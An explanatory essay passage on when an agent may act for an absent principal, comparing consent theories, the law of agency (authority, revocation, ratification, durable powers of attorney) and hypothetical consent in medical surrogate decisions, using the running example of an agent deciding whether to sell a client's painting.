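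Mara's agent in case A is in much the same position as Beth in the world without consent. If it sells the painting, there is a one-in-five chance that it has acted against Mara's wishes, and Mara has done nothing to take on that risk. But Bolinger argues only that communication is sufficient for consent and leaves open whether it is necessary, so her argument does not rule out that a silent decision could amount to consent. It is therefore a stronger reason to defend an agent who has permission than to fault one who has none.

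A defender of the mental-state view could also reply that Beth would be blameless if she relied on Arnold's signature, and that this protects her enough. Bolinger answers that conscientious people want to avoid doing wrong even when they wouldn't be to blame, and that someone still has to bear the consequences of the mistake. Her own account does not rule out every blameless wrong. If a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and mistakenly says that she saw the patient sign it, Bolinger holds that the doctor blamelessly wrongs the patient by operating.

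If Bolinger is right, Mara's unspoken change of mind in case B does not by itself cancel the permission she gave. She could have told her agent and did not, so she bears the risk. But Bolinger also says that communicated consent gives no permission if the recipient's best evidence undermines it. Bolinger is mainly concerned with evidence that the person never meant to consent, and Mara certainly meant it three years ago. If evidence of a later change of mind also counts, an agent that puts the chance at 0.4 may have lost its permission to sell.

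Renzo takes a position between the two views. He argues that full consent requires the person giving it to have the right state of mind and the person receiving it to be sensitive to that state of mind. If the receiver isn't, the consent is defective, and the receiver owes the giver something, such as an apology, an explanation or compensation. Suppose Mara had privately resolved to let her agent sell, and the agent sold without caring what she thought. She would have lost nothing she wanted to keep, but the agent would still owe her an apology.

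### How sure the agent has to be

Whatever consent is, an agent has to act on evidence that the principal has given it. According to *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero* (2019), Guerrero thinks that consent requires an attitude of affirmative endorsement and that many disputes about what consent is are really about how anyone can know of it. He holds that if you justifiably believe someone has this attitude, you are not culpable for acting on your belief, even if it is false and your act is therefore wrong.

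It is hard to know whether someone consents. They may have no view about many details of what they are agreeing to, and may endorse it only tentatively. They may also consent without consciously thinking about it, just as people believe many things they are not currently thinking about. And because they can change their mind, an agent who needs their consent has to know that they consent now. Mara's agent has excellent evidence that she consented three years ago but much weaker evidence that she still does.

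Guerrero holds that the amount of evidence needed depends on what is at stake. In his example, Jack and Jill each want to know whether a house is empty. They ask the neighbours, knock on the door, look through the windows, and repeat all this a week later. That is surely enough for Jack, who is counting the town's residents, but it is much less clear that it is enough for Jill, who is going to demolish the house if nobody lives there. Guerrero thinks Jill needs to investigate further, because higher moral stakes raise either the standard for justified belief or the standard for acting on a belief one already has.

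The expected-utility threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If the sale mattered ten times as much to Mara either way, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 150, the threshold would still be 0.6, but on Guerrero's view the agent would seem to need better evidence. An expected-utility maximiser also needs evidence about whether Mara wants the sale, while a consent theorist needs evidence about whether she has permitted it.

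*Elusive Consent* objects that a higher threshold leaves open which possibilities to check. Bolinger's more definite rule is that if a mistake would be serious and would mainly harm the other person, you may not rely on a weak sign of consent when you could easily get a much stronger one. So once Mara's plane has landed, her agent should phone her instead of interpreting her three-year-old instruction.

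The source of the evidence may matter too. Lackey argues in *Sexual Consent and Epistemic Agency* that someone can know that another person consents to sex and still not be entitled to act on that knowledge, most clearly when they learned of the consent second-hand. If this extends to property, it affects how the agent can use what Mara's sister says. If the sister says that Mara would want to sell, that only improves the agent's prediction. If she says that Mara told her the agent may sell, she is reporting actual permission, but Lackey's argument suggests that the agent may need to hear it from Mara. Selling a picture is less intimate than sex, though, and many people would accept a reliable relative's word that Mara had agreed.

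### Silence, inaction and ignorance

An agent who follows the consent standard will sometimes leave the principal worse off. In case A, it gives up an expected gain of 5 because Mara happened not to mention selling, and an agent who did this throughout its career would leave its principals much worse off. A consent theorist can reply that principals can avoid the loss by giving broad permissions in advance. Mara could have told her agent to sell anything if it received an excellent offer. This reply is weaker when she could not have foreseen the opportunity.

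Some consent theorists would also find permission in silence. Groll suggests that people who give presents rely on a tacit permission, which a friend can withdraw by showing that she hates what she receives. Counting silence as permission could make the consent standard much less wasteful, but if silence counted whenever an act was likely to be welcome, the agent would again be acting on predictions. Mara's silence is not consent under Bolinger's two conditions, because no custom treats an owner's silence as permission to sell her paintings, and Mara cannot speak up about an offer she does not know exists.

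The conditions are easier to meet in small matters, where mistakes are easy to correct and informal permission is useful. Lillehammer, who values consent without treating it as overriding, thinks insisting on an act of consent is often misguided when a gentle nudge would do, and can be perverse when asking would damage a fragile trust. And a client who wants a contract to cover every eventuality is asking for something incoherent.

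Another objection is that the consent standard favours doing nothing. Beth wrongs nobody by refusing to operate, but Mara's agent has agreed to look after her pictures. If the insurance lapsed while the agent waited for permission to renew it, she would have good reason to complain. A consent theorist can answer that Mara gave permission when she appointed the agent to arrange storage and insurance. That permission covers renewing a policy and moving a picture out of a flooded warehouse, but not selling the picture.

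This answer does not help with opportunities outside the agent's job. Mara may lose as much when her agent misses a sale as when it makes one she didn't want, but under the consent standard only the unwanted sale wrongs her. Consent theorists accept this difference because she has a right that others not sell her property but no general right that they improve her finances. Someone who judges the agent only by how well Mara's life goes will find the difference arbitrary.

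People often consent without knowing or caring what they have agreed to, so it may also seem odd to give consent so much importance. Lillehammer mentions buying a plane ticket online, where legally required consent can be little more than a formality. He adds that someone anxious about refusing requests can easily be manipulated by being asked. Enoch observes that people often choose from limited options, and that handing your wallet to a robber does not make it his. A well-informed prediction might reflect Mara's values better than hurried consent.

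But although a defect in someone's consent is a reason to doubt a permission they gave, it does not create one they never gave. If Mara agreed to sell without understanding what the painting was worth, her agent may have no valid permission in case B, and it still has none in case A. When the agent can reach her, it can tell her what she does not know and let her decide. Lillehammer thinks it can be worth asking even people who choose badly, since being asked may help them learn to decide for themselves, or keep that ability for longer.

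## The law of agency: acting on present wishes as reasonably understood

The law of agency combines parts of both standards. As under the consent standard, an agent has no power to act for the principal until the principal says or does something to confer it. But the agent must also believe, when it acts, that the principal wants the act done, so its prediction of her wishes matters too. The agent can lose authority if it predicts that she no longer wants something, but it cannot gain authority by predicting that she would want it.

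### Permission and belief

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority for an act only if it reasonably believes, based on the principal's manifestations, that she wishes the act. This test applies at the time of acting, so an agent that was sure of the principal's wishes when it received an instruction has to consider them again before carrying it out.

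Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal has designated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent who must drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in an unusual sense, that sense applies. Otherwise the agent should read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about and its duty of loyalty.

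The agent must actually believe that the principal wants the act done. Open Casebook describes a photographer, Pat, who authorises her business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit cheques. Anne understands from Pat's statements that she may not commit Pat to anything else. A cheque then arrives from a magazine, with a line on the back stating that endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. Anne doesn't believe that Pat wants the claims released, so under section 2.01 she has no authority to release them, even though doing so is arguably incidental to depositing the cheque.

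In case A, Mara has manifested nothing about selling. Appointing an agent to arrange storage and insurance does not imply permission to sell, since storing a picture does not require selling it. If the agent had sold two of her other pictures without asking, and she had known and not objected, her acquiescence would help make it reasonable to think she wanted it to keep selling. The agent would then be relying on her response to those sales as well as on what it knew of her tastes.

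In case B, the agent lacks the belief that section 2.01 requires. Section 3.09 leads to a similar result, because under it an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Mara need not send a message, or even know that the circumstances have changed.

The two sections leave a gap between them. An agent that put the probability at 0.5 would have no belief either way, so it could not claim to believe that Mara wished to sell, as section 2.01 requires, but it would also have no grounds to conclude that she would refuse. Section 2.01 seems to rule out selling. However, neither section gives a probability, and "reasonably believes" could mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. An expected-utility maximiser can calculate a threshold of 0.6 for Mara's painting, but a lawyer can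 say only that a loyal agent would want firmer grounds before doing something that could do serious harm and is hard to reverse.

The agent may also have failed Mara before tonight. DeMott explains that an agent must make reasonable efforts to inform the principal of facts material to the agent's duties, unless the principal has indicated that she does not want them. If the painter's prices rose tenfold and the agent never told Mara, the agent may be partly responsible for not knowing what she wants now.

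The sale of the painting can bind Mara even if her agent lacked actual authority. Suppose she told the buyer three years ago that her agent could sell it, and the buyer has no reason to think anything has changed. The agent then has apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. The sale binds Mara because the law protects the buyer's reasonable reliance, but the agent exceeded its actual authority and must compensate her for any loss.

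### A general grant to manage the collection

Suppose Mara had told her agent, "Manage my collection, and buy and sell as you think best." The agent could then sell the painting in case A. She has still never mentioned this painting or this buyer, but her words cover sales in general, and the agent reasonably believes she would want this one. Its estimate of 0.8, which gave it no power to sell before, is now enough if 0.8 amounts to a reasonable belief.

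"Manage my collection" on its own would be harder to interpret. If Mara is a dealer whose pictures are her stock, a manager who could not sell would be of little use to her. If she inherited the pictures and has never parted with one, a reasonable agent would take "manage" to mean looking after them. American Law Institute commentary on section 2.02 bases implied authority on the natural assumption that someone who wants a thing done also wants the necessary steps taken, but this helps the agent only once it knows what Mara wants done.

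DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes a principal's advance consent as continuing to "lurk" behind the agent's later dealings. It need not refer to each transaction, and it can bind the principal to a deal she no longer wants. This is consistent with a test based on present wishes, because the agent can act only on what it has reason to believe. If Mara had a general grant in force and turned against selling last month without giving any sign, her agent could still reasonably believe she wanted the sale, and would still have authority. The law here matches Bolinger's view that someone who has communicated permission bears the risk of a silent change of mind.

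General consent is not enough if the agent wants to buy the painting itself. The purchase would breach its duty of loyalty unless Mara, the principal, consented to that transaction or to a specified type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the agency. The agent would also have to deal fairly with her and disclose every fact that it knew or should know would affect her judgement. A good prediction that she would accept its price could not replace consent, fair dealing or disclosure. The law demands more specific consent here because the agent's loyalty is more doubtful than in cases A and B, where it has nothing to gain.

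### Horses, cobras, two buyers and a letter

DeMott holds that an agent's loyalty to the principal is the benchmark for interpreting her instructions, and that the agent should read them in light of her present wishes. Four hypothetical cases illustrate this, with verdicts that come from applying the Restatement's wording.

A stable owner tells her agent, "Buy no more horses." A week later someone offers the agent a superb mare at a third of its value, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that the owner would be delighted. An expected-utility maximiser who could not reach the owner would very probably buy the mare. Under agency law the agent may not, because the owner's only relevant manifestation of her wishes is a prohibition, and agents have a duty to comply with lawful instructions. The agent can still interpret the instruction. If the two have always used "horses" for racehorses and "ponies"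 for the animals children ride, buying a pony may not breach it. But an agent who accepts that the owner meant to exclude this mare and buys it anyway is replacing her instruction with one the agent thinks she should have given.

The second principal has a small private zoo and gives her agent broad discretion to buy whatever animals it thinks suitable. The agent buys a pair of cobras. Her words cover cobras, but they do not settle whether the agent may buy them. If the agent knows that schoolchildren feed the animals by hand, it can hardly believe that she wants venomous snakes. If she has a reptile house and has been complaining that it is empty, the purchase looks sensible. Here the agent's prediction of what she wants narrows a permission she expressed without limits. Asking only whether she consented to "whatever animals" would miss this, although a consent theorist could reach the same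 result by reading an unspoken condition into her consent.

The third principal authorises her agent to sell her house to either of two buyers, but says she prefers one. That buyer cannot raise the money before the sale has to close, so the agent sells to the other. The agent has authority because the principal wanted a sale and permitted either buyer. An act can therefore be one she wishes, in the sense of section 2.01, without being her first choice. If both buyers had made the same offer, the agent would have had no good reason to ignore her preference, and selling to the other buyer might have breached its duty of loyalty even though she had named him. If the agent had learned that she would now rather keep the house than sell it to the second buyer, it would have had no authority to sell to him.

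In the last case, an agent may spend up to $10,000 on a piano. The principal writes a letter raising the limit to $15,000, but the agent buys a piano for $12,000 the day before the letter arrives. The principal already approved of the higher price, so on the mental-state view of consent, the agent's only fault might be acting without evidence. But under agency law the agent lacked actual authority, because permission does not exist until the principal manifests it to the agent, and the letter had not yet arrived.

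The reverse happens if the letter cancels the purchase. Under section 3.10, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so an agent who reasonably buys the piano while the letter is in the post has acted with authority, even though the principal no longer wants it. An expected-utility maximiser would also excuse both agents for not knowing about the letters. But it would judge the first purchase by how likely the principal was to want a $12,000 piano, and might well approve of it.

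### Revocation

A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time by telling the agent, even if they had agreed otherwise. If Mara hires an agent for five years and dismisses it after one, she may have broken their contract and may owe compensation, but the agent's authority has still ended. The agent can also leave by telling the principal, but it breaches its duty of loyalty if it simply stops working and lets deadlines pass. DeMott describes agency as presupposing ongoing consent from both sides, and concludes that agency law enforces people's expressed changes of preference more readily than other areas of law may.

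This rule applies even when revocation is bad for the principal. Suppose Mara calls half an hour before the offer expires and tells the agent not to sell, because she mistakenly believes a museum will exhibit the painting. An agent that knew the truth and followed her informed preferences, as Harsanyi proposes, might sell anyway. Under agency law, the agent should tell her the truth about the museum. If she still refuses, or hangs up before the agent can explain, the agent has no authority to sell.

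A defender of the expected-utility standard can reply that an agent that overrides its principal will often be wrong, and that the principal will find it hard to rely on that agent in future. These may be good reasons for an agent that maximises expected utility to obey nearly every revocation. But they would be weaker in the rare case where the agent was certain it was right and nobody would find out, whereas section 3.10 makes no exception for that case.

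### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act after the agent has done it. If Mara ratifies the sale in case A, the law treats her agent as having had actual authority all along. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal must know all the material facts and must make clear which act she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge, so a prediction that she would have approved is not enough.

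In *Siener v. Zeff* (Colorado, 2008), a lawyer settled his client's injury claim against another driver for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client obtained $25,000 from a fund that protects the clients of dishonest lawyers. The driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that he had not clearly done so, since nothing he signed indicated that accepting the fund's payment would approve the settlement. He might have wanted his money back without wanting to settle for that amount.

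Silence can sometimes amount to ratification. If Mara had dealt with the same buyer through the same agent for years, and had always objected promptly to sales she disliked, the buyer might reasonably take a month's silence as approval. Keeping the money from a sale can also indicate approval. South African law is more cautious and treats a principal as having ratified only if her conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

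DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. Suppose the agent sells without authority and Mara can later either approve the sale or refuse it and keep the painting without loss. On the earlier figures, the sale is then worth 10 if she wants it and 0 if she does not. Its expected utility is 8 in case A and 4 in case B, the same as if the agent had asked her first. A maximiser that counted only Mara's utility would therefore have a reason to sell in both cases and let her decide afterwards.

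This advantage puts the buyer at risk. He may pass up other pictures because he believes he has bought Mara's, and lose them if she refuses. She can also wait to see how prices move, then approve the sale if they fall or sell elsewhere if they rise. DeMott treats ratification as a compromise between respecting the principal's consent and being fair to outsiders, and notes that legal systems strike the balance differently. The agent also takes a risk, because it has breached its duty by acting without authority and remains liable for any loss unless Mara releases it. Even her approval may not release it completely, since she might ratify a bad sale only to avoid a worse loss.

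The principal decides whether to ratify after the agent has acted, while expected utility depends on what the agent knew at the time. Mara can ratify a sale that her agent made recklessly, at a probability of 0.1, and reject one that it made carefully, at 0.95. A maximiser can accept both outcomes as a sensible way of deciding who bears the loss and still hold that only the careful sale was a good choice. This is a fair reply about ratification, but the duty to stay within one's authority is a rule about how to act, and in case A it forbids the sale that a maximiser recommends.

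### Binding oneself in advance

If an agent's loyalty is to the principal's present preferences, the principal can't rely on the agent to help her resist temptation. Suppose Mara knows that she will panic on the day of the sale and would later regret backing out. She tells her agent to accept the offer and to ignore her if she rings to stop it. When she rings that day, the agent must stop under section 3.10, because the revocation takes effect despite their earlier agreement. Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who asks his wife to hold him to his youthful ideals, would face the same problem if he asked an agent instead.

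People have good reasons to want such arrangements. A recovering gambler may want someone else to control his money, and a negotiator may get a better price if the other side knows she cannot give way. An agent who maximised the principal's expected utility over time might hold her to her plan. Refusing to let her bind herself seems to disregard her considered preference in favour of one she predicted and wanted to resist.

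Other parts of the law do let people bind themselves. If Mara signs a contract to sell the painting, she cannot cancel it just because she has changed her mind, and the buyer can claim compensation if she breaks it. If she transfers the painting to trustees under an irrevocable trust, they hold it on the terms she set, and she cannot change those terms with a telephone call. Trustees usually act in place of the people they serve, though they can also be agents if the person who created the trust keeps control over them.

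Someone who is an agent for some purposes may also have contractual rights to act against the principal's wishes. Auction houses are agents of the people whose pictures they sell, but their consignment agreements commonly let them consult experts even if the owner objects. They may also cancel a sale if they decide in good faith that the catalogue's attribution was wrong and that they could be liable to the buyer. Similarly, a stockbroker who has lent a client money may act as a creditor and sell the client's shares to recover the loan.

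The closest thing to an irrevocable agent is the holder of what the Restatement calls a power given as security. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell her painting if she does not repay the loan. Unless they agree otherwise, she cannot revoke this power, and it survives her death if the debt does. But she gives it to protect the lender, who is not her agent when using it. Someone who wants to bind herself purely for her own good cannot use this device, because the power must benefit its holder or a third person.

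These alternatives answer much of the objection. A principal who wants a final sale can contract with the buyer today, and one who wants to put money beyond her own reach can use a trust. Because other people can hold her to such commitments, it is useful to have one kind of relationship in which she keeps control. But a trust is an elaborate way to guard against one afternoon of panic, and no buyer may be ready to sign today. Legislatures have also not always thought the common-law rule best, and DeMott mentions a Maryland statute that displaces it for the hospitality industry.

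DeMott's claim is therefore more convincing as an account of what distinguishes agency than as a general theory of loyalty. A friend who had promised to keep Mara from backing out could be loyal to her in refusing to listen, but an agent could not, because the law defines an agent's role by her continuing control. Even then, a present wish changes the agent's authority only if she has expressed it or the agent has reason to recognise it.

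### When the principal can no longer decide

An agent who relies on the principal's present wishes loses that guidance if she becomes unable to form or express them. At common law, the principal's incapacity ended the agency, so a person with dementia lost her agent when she most needed one. According to *The Durable Power of Attorney*, in 1954 Virginia became the first American state to allow, by statute, a power of attorney that survives incapacity. People commonly use such a "durable" power to let a relative manage their money in old age.

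The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model for state legislation by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, makes every power of attorney under it durable unless the document says otherwise. A durable power stays in effect if the person who granted it becomes incapacitated. An earlier model law had the opposite default. The drafters assumed that most people would want their agent to continue after incapacity, to avoid needing a court-appointed guardian. Their definition of incapacity also covers people who are missing, in prison, or abroad and unable to return. Mara would not be incapacitated just because she is on a flight until tomorrow morning.

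Under section 114 of the Act, the agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations so far as it actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest (Whitton, 2013, *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*). It must also act honestly and stay within the powers she granted. Whitton, who was the Act's Reporter, explains that putting her expectations first reflects a preference for substituted judgement. The principal cannot alter these duties in the power of attorney. According to FindLaw, Utah has added a duty to comply with the terms of the power of attorney.

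The order leaves room for dispute about what counts as an expectation. Whitton asks whether the agent needs specific instructions or can rely on the principal's general values. For guardians, she and Lawrence Frolik propose that the guardian should look first for directions and expressed wishes, then for general statements, past actions and values, and only then turn to best interest. Best interest can include effects on other people that a reasonable person in the principal's position would consider. The guardian would have to do some investigation, because the proposal covers wishes the guardian could find out as well as those already known. Whitton suggests that lawyers could write the same sequence into a power of attorney.

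Suppose Mara had signed a durable power of attorney covering sales of her pictures and then suffered a severe stroke. In case A, her agent would have no instruction about the painting, but under Whitton and Frolik's approach it could infer from her habits and values that she would want to sell. In case B, the three-year-old instruction would be good evidence of her wishes, but so would her later decision to hang the picture above her desk. Whitton warns that detailed written expectations can become "frozen in time" and prevent an agent from responding to new circumstances.

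She illustrates the point with Douglas, a client who names his wife as his agent and his eldest son as her successor. Douglas and his wife have always decided together how much to help each of their three children, and he has not written down his expectations so that his wife can respond as the children's needs change. The son knows none of this history, because his parents have kept it private. The same wording would therefore give him much less guidance than it would give his mother, so Douglas decides to give him narrower powers.

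An agent still needs permission, even when it can predict what the principal would want. Under the Act, an agent with a general power to do everything the principal could do may not make gifts or change who will receive her life insurance unless the document expressly grants those powers. If Mara's document does not mention gifts, her agent cannot pay her niece's university fees as a gift, even if it is sure she would have paid them.

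### Managing someone's affairs without being asked

Civil-law countries, whose legal systems draw on Roman law, give predictions a larger role. Their doctrine of *negotiorum gestio* covers people who manage another person's affairs without being asked. The usual example is a neighbour who repairs an absent owner's roof after a storm. Common-law courts have generally been less willing to make an owner pay for help she did not request.

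The German Civil Code requires the neighbour to act in the owner's interest, taking account of her actual or presumed will. He must notify her as soon as possible and wait for her decision, unless delay would be dangerous. If the repair was in her interest and matched her actual or presumed will, he can recover his expenses as if she had asked him to do it. If it was against her will and he should have realised this, he must compensate her for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully. An owner can insist on leaving her roof unrepaired, with limited exceptions, such as duties that must be performed in the public interest.

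The neighbour's repair must pass two separate tests: it must serve the owner's interest, and it must be something she would have wanted. An expected-utility maximiser would instead weigh everything together. The doctrine also suits rescues better than bargains. Mara's agent in case A could argue that she would presumably welcome the sale and that the offer would expire before she landed, but losing a chance of profit is less obviously a danger than rain coming through a roof. Even if the agent won that argument, the doctrine alone would not give it the power under German law to sell the painting in her name. The doctrine mainly settles who owes what to whom after the intervention, so the buyer would still need Mara's approval.

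## Hypothetical consent and patients who cannot be asked

The German neighbour who repairs an absent owner's roof and the surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim both act for someone who has not consented. Defenders of hypothetical consent think it can still matter that the person would have consented if asked.

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *The Original Position* (1975), he criticised John Rawls for defending principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. In his example, the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just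 because he would have agreed on Monday.

The objection applies to Mara's agent in case A, because her power to permit a sale has no effect until she uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares relying on hypothetical consent to offering a thirsty person water that would have existed if things had gone differently. He still thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent, and he tries to explain when.

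### Whether the imagined consent does any work

Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. Suppose a blood transfusion will save an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it. Enoch sets out the worry as an argument:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of her own reasons, such as wanting to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of another, it also holds because of whatever lies behind that other thing.
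4. The transfusion is therefore permissible because of her reasons, and her imagined consent does no work.

Enoch accepts that the patient's reasons underlie the permission, but denies that this makes her consent redundant. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist explaining its effect on a cell may need to know only that it is soluble. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed.

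This reply works better for some kinds of hypothetical consent than for others. In another of Enoch's examples, a stranger is about to cross an unstable bridge. You cannot warn him, because you share no language and the interpreter has not arrived, so you hold him back. You don't need to know why he would turn back if he knew the bridge was unstable. But if you appeal to what someone would accept if they were rational, you are already judging their reasons, and their hypothetical consent may add nothing to your judgement.

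### Needles and Christian Science

Enoch asks what actual consent is for in order to find out when hypothetical consent can replace it. He compares five patients who need a transfusion to survive. One is unconscious and would happily have agreed. Two, one conscious and one unconscious, would refuse because they are afraid of needles. The other two, again one conscious and one unconscious, are Christian Scientists who would refuse on religious grounds.

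Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the unconscious patient who would have agreed and the unconscious patient who is afraid of needles. He is unsure about the other three, but he is confident that treating either Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the corresponding patient with a fear of needles. What the patients would have said cannot explain the difference between the unconscious Christian Scientist and the unconscious patient who fears needles, because both would have refused. Rationality cannot explain it either, since we can suppose that both refusals are irrational. Enoch also rules out later gratitude, because he thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist's faith would allow her to be glad afterwards.

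Enoch's explanation is that one refusal runs deeper than the other. The Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal and wants to be someone who acts on it. The other patient may want to be rid of his fear and hope that his love of life will outweigh it. Enoch takes this idea of higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Overriding the Christian Scientist's refusal violates something central to who she is, whether or not she is awake.

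Hypothetical consent can therefore serve nonalienation (living by one's own deep commitments) but not sovereignty (having the last word). Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. His deep commitments do not include salt, but he should decide what he puts on his food. If he has asked for the salt, it doesn't matter what he would have asked for in other circumstances.

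### Which cases this covers

Enoch's account covers patients who are unconscious, have left no refusal and would have agreed to treatment. He thinks sovereignty matters less for them because they cannot make a decision for anyone to respect. The account does not extend to sex, where each person's final say is so important that hypothetical consent cannot make up for a refusal. It also does not extend to political authority, because people whose dictator governed in line with all their deepest commitments would still be living under a dictatorship. Enoch suggests that contracts, too, are mainly about sovereignty, which may be why Dworkin's objection is so convincing.

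The account therefore gives Mara's agent little help. Selling her painting means making a contract about her property, and getting a good price is unlikely to be among her deepest commitments. The agent would have a better argument if Mara had spent her life trying to get this painter's work into public museums and tonight's offer came from one. Keeping the painting would then frustrate something she cared about deeply. Even so, the agent would be making a decision that belongs to her, and she will be able to make such decisions again tomorrow.

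What someone would say can also conflict with their commitments. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as devout as any other but who, if awake, would have lost his nerve and begged for blood. His commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch admits he does not know what the doctor should do. He also mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. If Mara is like that, selling could upset her even if the agent is right that she would say yes.

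### From written wishes to best interests

Enoch can stipulate what the patients in his examples would have chosen, but a hospital has to find out. Medical ethicists usually recommend that doctors first follow the patient's advance directive, a statement about future treatment made while competent, if one exists and covers the situation. Otherwise, a surrogate, usually a relative, should use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have. If nobody can tell what the patient would have decided, the decision should be based on the patient's best interests.

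Hospitals often need more than an advance directive, because many people never write one and no directive foresees every situation. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explain that most American states use a fixed order of relatives to select a surrogate for patients who did not choose one. The state then instructs the surrogate to use substituted judgement.

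Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a valid advance refusal that covers the treatment binds the doctors. Otherwise, whoever decides, including an attorney the patient appointed, must act in the patient's best interests. The Act has no separate step for substituted judgement, but it requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and to consult relatives and carers where practicable. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court said that the decision-maker should look at the patient's welfare from the patient's point of view.

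An English doctor and an American surrogate will therefore often ask the same questions and reach the same answer. They can disagree when the patient would probably have chosen something that was bad for the patient. The American surrogate should follow that choice, whereas the English doctor weighs it against the rest of the patient's welfare. In Groll's terms, the patient's probable wish can be substantially decisive in England, but only an actual refusal is structurally decisive.

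A refusal of life-sustaining treatment counts under the Act only if the patient puts it in writing, signs it before a witness and states that it applies even if life is at risk. A demand for treatment, however carefully worded, does not bind the doctors.

### The card in Mrs Malette's purse

In June 1979, Georgette Malette arrived at an Ontario hospital after a car crash, bleeding heavily and unable to discuss treatment. A nurse found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. The doctor on duty, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave her blood because he decided she would die without it. She recovered and sued him.

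In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a finding of battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without their consent, and an award of $20,000 for mental distress. The court accepted that doctors may normally treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without waiting for consent. But Mrs Malette's card removed that permission, because she had anticipated an emergency and refused in advance.

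Shulman had argued that he could not be sure the card still expressed her wishes. She might have changed her beliefs, signed under pressure from her church or failed to understand the medical risks. The court found no evidence for any of these possibilities and said the card's wording was clear. A doctor could not set aside a refusal merely by imagining ways it might be out of date. Shulman had to justify his doubts, since he wanted to depart from the patient's words.

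Mrs Malette's card would probably not bind a doctor under the later English Act, because no one had witnessed it. It would still be strong evidence of her wishes and beliefs, and a doctor judging her best interests would have to take it seriously.

### The refusal that AE may have outgrown

The English High Court decided *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* in 2003, before the Act. The patient, AE, was a young woman whose mother had brought her up as a Jehovah's Witness. In 2001 she signed a form refusing blood, which said it would remain in force until she revoked it in writing. Two years later she was gravely ill in hospital and unable to communicate. Her father, a Muslim, asked the court to declare that the doctors could lawfully give her blood.

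He had evidence that she was engaged to a Muslim man, had promised to convert to Islam and had stopped attending Jehovah's Witness meetings. She had never revoked the form in writing, but Mr Justice Munby held that this did not matter, because people can change their minds by word or conduct, whatever an earlier document says. AE's refusal had rested entirely on her faith, so he concluded that it no longer applied once she had left that faith.

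Munby placed the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an advance refusal exists, still stands and covers the treatment. If real doubt remains, the court should resolve it in favour of preserving life. The Mental Capacity Act is similar in approach, and under it an advance refusal lapses if the patient has done anything clearly inconsistent with the refusal still being their fixed decision. A doctor who gives treatment is protected from liability unless satisfied that a valid refusal applies.

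The two courts disagreed less than their verdicts suggest. Shulman could only speculate about what Mrs Malette might have come to think, whereas AE's father could point to things she had done. Each court might have ruled the other way on the other's facts. But they would probably differ over a patient whose conduct was ambiguous, such as a Witness who had missed a few months of meetings. The Ontario court started from the refusal and asked whether there was good reason to doubt it, whereas Munby started from the patient's life and asked whether the refusal was secure enough to justify her death.

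Munby's rule resembles a high threshold for relying on an old instruction. If dying because of a refusal she had abandoned would be nine times as bad for AE as receiving unwanted blood, her doctors should withhold blood only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that she still refuses it. But the ratio depends on AE's beliefs. For a devout Witness, unwanted blood might be worse than death, and the dispute was over whether AE was still devout.

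### How well relatives predict

When there is no directive, much depends on how well relatives can judge what the patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues describe a review of 16 studies that tested this. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would accept in imaginary situations, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life. In one, patients were asked whether doctors should restart their heart after months in a coma from which recovery was unlikely.

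Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no better than those assigned by state law. Discussing those wishes beforehand did not help either, and several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that guessing at random between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right half the time.

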